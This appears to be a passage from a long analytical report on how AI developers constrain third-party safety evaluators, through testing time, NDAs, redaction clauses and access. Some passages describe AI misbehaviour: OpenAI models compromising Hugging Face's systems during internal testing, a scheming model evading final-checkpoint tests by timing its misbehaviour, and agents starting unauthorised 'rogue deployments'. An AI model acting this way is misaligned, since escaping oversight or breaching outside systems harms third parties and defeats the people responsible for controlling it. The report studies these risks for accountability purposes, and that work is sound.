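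The same calculation works with counts. Of 1,000 remarks about short testing time, 950 are accurate. In 665 of those cases, the time was too short to answer the question. The developer set the limit in 399 of the 665, and in about 200 of those it had no other information that made up for the short testing.

Each of the four premises has a probability of at least 50%, but the chance that all four are true is only one in five. A rater who checks only whether each premise is plausible will accept all four, and then accept a conclusion that the argument does not make likely. For the combined chance to reach 50%, the rater would have to give each premise a probability of about 84%.

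The 20% is the probability that this argument succeeds. The developer may have rushed in some other way, perhaps by leaving open a question that the evaluator never examined. If that happened in one in ten of the other 800 cases, it would add 80 rushed releases to the 200, and the probability that a release was rushed would be 28%.

### Facts that would change the estimate

More evidence could strengthen the weakest premises the most, so a rater should look for facts about who set the limit and what else the developer knew. The table gives illustrative percentages for the four premises, first for the remark alone and then with additional facts.

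| What the rater knows | Remark accurate | Time too short | Developer set limit | Gap unfilled | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remark alone | 95 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| The exact dates of access | 100 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 21 |
| The developer refused a request for more time | 95 | 90 | 95 | 50 | 41 |
| The developer moved the release date forward during testing | 95 | 70 | 90 | 75 | 45 |
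| Both the refusal and the earlier date | 95 | 90 | 95 | 75 | 61 |
| The evaluator was short of staff | 95 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 7 |
| The developer's own tests answered the question | 95 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 4 |

Exact access dates add almost nothing to a judgment about whether a release was rushed, although a rater conducting a survey is most likely to ask how long access lasted. Asking whether any evaluator had requested more time, and what the developer replied, would be far more useful.

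If a developer refused an evaluator's request for more testing time, that supports the claim that the release was rushed, because it shows that the developer would not wait. The request also suggests that the evaluator had work left that it considered worth doing. This inference is weaker, since elicitation has no natural end and an evaluator might ask for another week after any test. A request that named the unfinished experiment would be much better evidence than a general request for more time.

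Moving a release to an earlier date probably shortens the developer's own tests as well as the evaluator's, so other evidence is less likely to make up for the evaluator's short window. A developer looks hasty if it moves the launch up after a competitor's announcement while tests are still running. But if it does so because every test finished early with good results, the release doesn't look rushed, and the figures in the table would be much too high.

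The best evidence that a release was rushed would be an internal record from before the launch in which the developer's staff listed a safety question as unresolved and relevant to the release. If the company then kept to its planned date, it rushed by definition. The rater would not need the evaluator's remark, whether METR had three weeks or three months to test.

### Harm before the release

Another objection is that the weeks before a public release are the wrong period to examine, because a model can do serious harm while only its developer has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars, which suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model also poses risks to the public before its release, because a thief could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody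 intended.

In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later said it had temporarily slowed model development. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught such an incident, because this one arose much earlier in development.

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, add that if a planned public release is what prompts an evaluation, a model that a company builds only for its own use may get no outside testing at all. The researchers recommend continuous assessment from inside the company.

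Apollo Research has another reason for testing earlier checkpoints, which is that a model may be scheming. It says a scheming model can get through tests of the final checkpoint undetected only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal the problem, before training has hidden it. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain. If it is right, an evaluator could spend an extra month with the finished model and find nothing.

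These organisations propose different alternatives. METR's minimum is to test for dangerous capabilities before a company puts a model into wide internal use. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as when it first exceeds the best previous models during training, or when the developer later gives it new tools. METR and Apollo stand to benefit if developers accept the objection, because both do the kind of embedded work that would then grow, but the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the objection regardless.

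A longer pre-release window would do little to reduce these risks. Suppose a company's staff start using a model widely on 1 June, an evaluator receives it on 1 September, and the public release is planned for 22 September. A rater complains that three weeks is too short, so the company delays the release until 13 October. The evaluator then has six weeks, but staff still used the model for three months before any outsider tested it, and they keep using it during the delay. This order of events is realistic, since OpenAI said in its own survey answer for GPT-5.5 that outside tests finished only after the model was in broad internal use.

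A remark about short testing time in the final weeks is therefore almost no evidence of whether a developer guarded against harm inside the company. A developer that let its staff use an untested model for months and one that had outsiders test it first could both give METR three weeks before launch, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The remark is stronger evidence about harm by outside users, such as criminals who want help with a cyberattack. METR still considers pre-release testing probably necessary for these risks and does not want developers to stop doing it.

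If developers let outsiders test earlier, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Apollo Research, a short final window will become weaker evidence that a release was rushed, even for those risks. Suppose this earlier testing answered most of the evaluator's questions, lowering the probability of an unfilled gap from 50% to 20%. With the other three percentages unchanged, the probability that all four premises hold would fall from 20% to 8%.

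## What contracts let evaluators publish

A developer's refusal to give an evaluator more testing time is some of the best evidence a rater could have that the developer rushed the release. But evaluators test unreleased models under contracts that may bar them from publishing the refusal, or even the number of testing days.

### Clauses that can stop or soften a remark

The basic contract is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the evaluator promises to keep secret what it learns from the developer. An NDA can prevent an evaluator from saying anything about short testing time, because the dates on which it had an unreleased model are themselves confidential. A competitor that knew when METR received a checkpoint could guess when the developer planned to launch. METR (2026) describes six internal confidentiality levels and places evaluation timelines for non-public models at the most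 restricted end, along with the models' capabilities and the developer's identity. Only the researchers directly involved may know this information, and they use codenames to discuss it. After the model's release, the dates are less sensitive, but the evaluator may still need permission to publish them.

Many contracts also include publication review, which lets the developer read the evaluator's text before it is published. A developer that can only read and comment cannot block a remark, but its review can lead the evaluator to soften the wording. For example, an evaluator that expects the developer's lawyers to read every sentence may write "limited time" instead of "too little time", and outsiders would not know that it had softened the remark.

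Some contracts also require the developer to approve the text. The developer can then block a remark about short testing time, unless the contract limits the grounds for refusal. It can also use its approval to bargain, since an evaluator may give up one sentence to get the rest of its report published.

A redaction clause lets the developer remove certain information from a report before publication. If the clause covers all non-public information, the developer can remove the number of testing days unless that number is already public. If it covers only trade secrets, the number would rarely qualify, but an explanation of why the time was short might. For example, METR's account of the late bug warning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max revealed something about how OpenAI had prepared the model. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right of redaction, with the evaluator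 keeping editorial control so that the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

The developer may also be able to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, which include time to fix findings before they become public. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before the company fixes it. A remark about short testing time wouldn't help attackers, but a delay usually holds back the whole report. Journalists and customers can take the remark into account if it appears on launch day, but many of them will have moved on to the next model if it appears two months later.

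A clause that lets the evaluator say that the developer removed something works in the evaluator's favor. It cannot restore a deleted remark, but it makes deletion less attractive. If a developer removed "we had one week", the evaluator might then write that the developer had removed information about testing time, which could look worse than the one-week limit.

Developers combine these clauses differently. According to grading sheets that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. OpenAI let evaluators publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but work done before release fell under an NDA and needed prior approval. Remarks about short testing time describe the period before release, so the exemption for independent tests does not cover them.

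### METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's reports on GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, both include a note on independence. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for both reports. In the later note, METR attributes this requirement to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared, which included the raw chain of thought, details of incidents inside the company, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's spring 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

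The communications team's role may worry readers more than the lawyers' role, since the communications team looks after the company's public image. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. It says it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic.

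This is reassuring about June, but an informal understanding is weak protection for the future. METR acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that had since become public. The same limit applies to testing time. Once OpenAI had published its figure of 15 days for o3, METR could repeat it without revealing anything. Neither party published dates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR may have thought them unimportant, since cheating was the main obstacle to its measurement, or it may have regarded them as confidential.

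METR has been more specific about what it removed from the GPT-5 report. In a comment on LessWrong, Sato, who works at METR, listed three redactions:

- details and exact wording of the checklist of assurances that OpenAI had given METR
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context around the interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these affected METR's conclusions or tone.

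Only the third redaction might have concerned testing time, because the interim report came at the end of METR's three weeks of work. The missing context may have included a comment on the schedule, but it could just as well have described what METR had told OpenAI about an unreleased model. The redaction did not hide how long METR had, since the date of the interim report and the figure of three weeks both became public. Sato's assurance is evidence against a deleted complaint, which would presumably have changed the report's tone. Outsiders cannot check that assurance, but METR did volunteer the list of redactions, which most evaluators have not done.

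Because OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, METR warned readers not to interpret the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Sato had described the GPT-5 report in similar terms. A rater who treats these reports as independent audits is therefore claiming more for them than METR does. METR still called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and said it liked being able to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It also thought it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

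### Who writes the system card

An evaluator has even less control over what the developer publishes about the evaluation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards contain excerpts that it writes or agrees on with the evaluator, with "the company having the final say". OpenAI also sends the evaluator its own summary of the findings before release to check the facts. The evaluator can correct factual errors in the summary but cannot require OpenAI to add a sentence.

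OpenAI can leave an evaluator's remarks about short testing time out of a system card. The o3 system card omits METR's remark, perhaps only to keep the summary brief, and the public learned of it because METR published its own report. An evaluator that publishes nothing itself would have had no way to tell readers that its testing time was short.

Raters who read only system cards will therefore miss some of the evaluators' remarks and may find others that came from the developer. Developers sometimes include unflattering details even when they control the text, as Anthropic did when it admitted to "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

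### New terms for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, evaluators see far more of a developer's secrets, so both sides have more reason to agree in advance on what may be published. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under this arrangement, whereas METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol did not let it publish anything until OpenAI approved it.

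METR had already commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers learn more from this than from a notice that something is missing, because someone who has seen the text can tell them whether the developer had a good reason to remove it.

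OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The public will probably hear least from Goodfire. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run.

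Apollo has explained its terms in more detail in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It also plans to list the questions it could not assess, which would be a natural place to mention short testing time.

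A stricter rule applies to information from OpenAI's staff. Apollo cannot publish anything based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers moved a launch two weeks earlier while safety tests were still running. On the illustrative figures above, that fact would raise the probability that the argument from a time remark succeeds from 20% to 45%. Apollo could publish it only with OpenAI's attestation or with proof from another source, such as a dated planning document, which OpenAI might then redact as confidential. The attestation rule therefore restricts evidence that would make time remarks much more informative, though Apollo needs no attestation to say how many weeks it had, because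 it knows that from its own work.

Transluce's terms are the most useful to a rater. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked for a seventh week and OpenAI refused, it could presumably tell the public. Raters would then know that OpenAI had refused more time, which they can't learn from a remark that only says testing was short.

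Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about such models. Strictly speaking, the length of a test is not a result, though OpenAI might still redact it as non-public information. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will see any remark about testing time that OpenAI removes.

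### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's agreements disappointed many AI safety researchers, because in September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

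In reply, OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and use an established process to get statements from the company about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

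The two sides are partly judging the programme against different promises. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found it plausible that they met the accord. They fall short of the pledge as Altman worded it, because evaluators could talk only to approved staff and could not read the company's messages, which would be unusual restrictions for an employee.

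Most of this criticism concerns what assessors can see rather than what they can publish. Apollo and Transluce have better publication terms than METR had in June, since they can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affect their conclusions. But evaluators can't publish information they never receive. If OpenAI's staff complained on Slack that a test was too short, none of the four assessors would be likely to find out.

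### A report with most of its key evidence removed

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, published on 5 November 2026, shows how redaction works when the evidence is highly sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

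Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used that right in the opening summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), writing that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

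Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but often cannot check the reasoning. METR reported no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.) The remaining public evidence is mainly a statistical argument from benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main estimate from those scores was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone with only the public evidence could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was much smaller than METR believes.

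Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. This may be true, since METR called the missing evidence the most informative. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it all together. The redacted material may therefore include reasons to doubt the case as well as evidence for it.

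A few weeks before the report appeared, METR's Ajeya Cotra, expressing a personal view, argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra added that publishing evidence and methods helps readers tell competent evaluators from those that are too friendly to the companies, but accepted that redactions to protect intellectual property would make perfect transparency impossible. Readers can at least see that the November report falls well short of this ideal.

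Anthropic left at least one inconvenient conclusion unredacted. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had the same right to redact non-public information from this review, but the disagreement still appeared in the first sentence of the summary.

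Anthropic also did not redact the start and end dates of METR's work, the approximate number of staff or the number of interviews. Two and a half people working five days a week for eleven weeks provide about 140 working days, a figure that nobody can calculate for METR's evaluation of o3. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions helps to explain this, since a competitor cannot build a better model by learning that METR spent eleven weeks in Anthropic's offices. Under a clause that developers use mainly to protect technical secrets, the length of a test should be one of the easiest facts to publish.

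### Which remarks got through

The published record supports this for OpenAI too. METR's report on GPT-5 stated how long the work took, even though OpenAI had to approve the report. METR also published remarks about its limited time with o1-preview and o3. Either OpenAI reviewed those remarks under the rule it later described for work done before release and allowed them, or no clause prevented METR from publishing them.

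METR has also publicly reported limits on its access at OpenAI. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, METR could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's report for this.

These examples show that the clauses did not bar time remarks in general, but not how many remarks evaluators cut from a draft or never wrote because they expected an objection. Such losses can change how much weight a rater should give the published remarks. Suppose evaluators would write a time remark after 60 of 100 rushed releases and 30 of 100 unrushed ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If developers remove half the remarks in each group, 30 and 15 remain, and the ratio is still 2. But if they remove 40 of the 60 and 10 of the 30, 20 remain in each group. The ratio falls to 1, so a published remark is no longer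 evidence of whether the developer rushed.

Reviewers acting in good faith could still remove remarks unevenly in this way. After a rushed release, an evaluator is more likely to mention a late checkpoint or a change to the launch date, and a reviewer checking for confidential information is more likely to object to those details than to a number of weeks. The opposite could also happen if evaluators fight harder to keep a remark when they think the developer behaved badly. A rater would have to compare evaluators' drafts with what they published to find out, and neither evaluators nor developers have released the drafts. Some contracts may also allow a silent exit, where the developer leaves an assessment without the public being told, so there may be no draft to compare.

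## What evaluators have reasons not to say

An evaluator that is contractually free to publish complaints may still leave one out, because the developer decides whether to give the evaluator access next time. METR tested o3 in April 2025 and could test GPT-5 that summer only because OpenAI invited it back.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. A company either opts in to an outside test or commissions and pays for one, and it controls the terms either way. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in strengthening evaluators' position, but the dependence they describe is hard to dispute. It is much harder to find out how much that dependence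 changes what evaluators write. Readers can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out, so the most direct evidence comes from evaluators who admit to holding back.

### METR's account of its own judgment

METR made such an admission in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

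The companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR was freer than it had been with GPT-5. Even so, it wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design, including METR's decision to let companies leave without the public being told. It also influenced smaller judgments, such as how readily METR objected to redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim, and it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

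METR said it omitted the claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A reader who commented on the summary left out this reason, writing that METR had refrained from unflattering claims "to preserve working relationships". Any careful writer would cut such claims, but METR listed these cuts among the effects of its relationships, which suggests that it might have kept an equally weak claim that was harmless to the company. If so, the report is slightly biased in the companies' favor even if every sentence in it is true.

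The same test would affect what an evaluator writes about time. METR can use its own calendar to defend the statement that it had three weeks with a model. It would struggle to defend the claim that OpenAI allowed only three weeks because OpenAI wanted to launch before Google, since the proof would be in OpenAI's files. METR might also consider the motive irrelevant to whether the model was dangerous. It would then keep the number of weeks and cut the explanation, which a rater needs most.

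METR's reluctance to invite comparisons is a bigger problem for raters, because their job is to compare companies. An evaluator that got six weeks from one developer and one week from another could write two accurate reports without mentioning how long it had in either case. METR may have had a better reason than politeness, since a company that expected to look worst might have refused to join a voluntary study. Still, raters can't conclude that the four companies treated METR equally well just because METR didn't describe any differences.

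In its defence, METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". This is believable, because METR volunteered facts that embarrass it, and its main finding was uncomfortable for the companies. However, this defence covers only what METR wrote, not what it left out. The main finding also concerned four companies together, so none of them had to answer for it alone. METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and asked for clearer standards on what information assessors and the public should receive in future assessments.

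### Money, tokens and friendships

METR's funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so it would not lose a fee by publishing an unfavorable report. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR does accept free access and tokens from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and describes the tokens as "significant". It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would harm more than METR's tests of that company's models.

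Access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens. An evaluator with independent funding does not need AI companies as customers, but it still needs them for access to unreleased models. In its plans for 2026, METR (2025) proposed to partner with AI companies on regular assessments and combine the results into industry-wide public reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, advertises the "unprecedented access" that made the Frontier Risk Report possible. If the companies stopped cooperating, METR would have much less of this work to show its donors.

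Staff may also have personal reasons to be gentle with developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges praises METR's candor but argues that an accountant with comparable ties to the people under audit, such as having lived with or dated them, would probably have to withdraw. SE Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, adding that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

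The comparison with accountants is reasonable, although there are many more qualified accountants than qualified AI evaluators. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few evaluators who understand the models. Those friends also do not always side with the company's management, and one on a developer's safety team may want the criticism published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. The operational part is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet, and METR staff have been working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment since October.

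Evaluators that charge developers for their work risk losing a customer as well as access. Google DeepMind has said that it pays its outside evaluators, and in 2026 it named Apollo Research as one of them. If Apollo was paid for that work, it runs a risk that METR does not. Anthropic has taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as an example of an evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for.

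Evaluators also have ties to one another. The British AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR. A rater who finds both names in a system card should not assume that the two are unconnected, though the funding gives METR no obvious reason to go easy on a developer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody can easily measure how much such ties distort evaluations of AI models, because the right answer is seldom known. Pollution audits are easier to check, since someone can go back to the chimney and measure again. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

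Gujarat required certain factories to have regular pollution audits by outside firms, but each factory chose and paid its auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on a randomised trial with 473 factories. About half of them kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended partly on their accuracy.

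Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

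Under the old system, a clean audit was weak evidence that a factory was within the limit. Of 100 factories, 59 exceeded the limit, and the auditors reported 7. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 (56%) of the 93 factories with a clean audit were over the limit. A clean audit therefore lowered the probability that a factory was over the limit by only three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

The same result is unlikely among evaluators of AI models. METR gets no fee from the developer, and its influence depends on a reputation for accuracy that a small pollution auditor might never have had. The auditors also falsified numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to be tempted to leave out a sentence. Omission is less serious but much harder to catch, because nobody can go back and measure it. The trial therefore doesn't show how many complaints AI evaluators suppress.

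AI developers choose who tests them, as clients did under the old system. The trial cannot show how much this mattered by itself, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking at the same time. An evaluator that takes no fee but still needs an invitation avoids one source of pressure, but nobody knows how much of the total pressure that removes.

The result also matters for new laws, because Gujarat's audits were already compulsory and this did not make them honest. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Developers could then no longer avoid all outside scrutiny. But if each developer can still choose its auditor, an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the next year's work to a milder competitor.

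### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a developer's employees for information, and those employees can lose their jobs. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* described reports that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers and that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

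OpenAI gave its account a week later, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done.

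Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

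Much of this could be true at once. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. An outsider would need to know what the messages contained to decide between the accounts. OpenAI did not turn against METR itself, since it announced an embedded assessment with METR in November.

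The dismissals could make evaluators' reports less informative whichever account is right. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety at OpenAI. Employees are often the only people who can tell an evaluator that managers moved a launch date or turned down a request for another week, and after October some may prefer not to. An evaluator who is told may leave it out of the report to protect the employee, even if no contract forbids publication.

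### Criticism that METR published anyway

METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

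Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Its more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

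METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

METR published a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to the first. The second version takes the expected changes into account and keeps the same verdict. METR also published an appendix on the differences between the two versions and recommended that readers use the original. Outsiders can rarely check directly whether a developer's response softened an evaluator's text.

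METR kept its access after the criticism. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Five days later, METR published another critical review, of what Anthropic's August report said about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing from it, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

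Anthropic may value the criticism, and it may also have noticed that an evaluator who never criticises a company does little to reassure the public. SE Gyges writes that embedding METR as a supposed check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's published reviews do not fit that description well, because in them METR calls Anthropic's main safety argument inadequate, which an evaluator chosen to provide cover would be unlikely to do.

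Still, METR has not tested Anthropic's tolerance for criticism very far. In both of these reviews, and in its November review of the August report's section on automated research, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or its early warning threshold but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could accept all three reviews without withdrawing a model or delaying a launch. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it wrote that a model was too dangerous to release.

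A remark that METR had three weeks with a model is much milder than any of these criticisms, so fear of losing access probably does not stop METR from saying so. An accusation that the developer rushed the release would be closer to the untested kind, because it criticizes a decision. METR is also better placed to speak up than most evaluators, because it is well known and has other funding, and journalists would notice if a developer dropped it. A small evaluator that depended on one developer for most of its work would have more reason to keep quiet.

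### Reasons to complain about time

Evaluators also have reasons to mention short testing time even when the developer has done nothing wrong. They generally want more time and deeper access, and a public remark is an easy way to ask for them. Kalkar and colleagues make the same complaint for the profession as a whole, writing that developers reportedly demand "razor-thin evaluation turnaround timelines".

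A caveat also protects an evaluator whose results turn out to be wrong. METR, for instance, warned that its estimate for o3 might be too low. If someone with a better scaffold later got much more out of the model, the warning would keep METR from looking careless. If the estimate turned out to be right, the warning would have done METR almost no harm. An evaluator that thinks this way will add a caveat whether or not its testing was rushed.

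Evaluators who want to protect themselves and be invited back have reason to write "We had limited time", which accuses nobody. Adding that the developer refused them another week would protect them little more and might annoy the developer. We would therefore expect many mild remarks and few accusations, which is what evaluators have published. METR did not say who had limited its time with o3. Alex Meinke of Apollo did accuse OpenAI of narrowing an assessment, but he did so under an agreement that expressly let Apollo explain the limits of its work.

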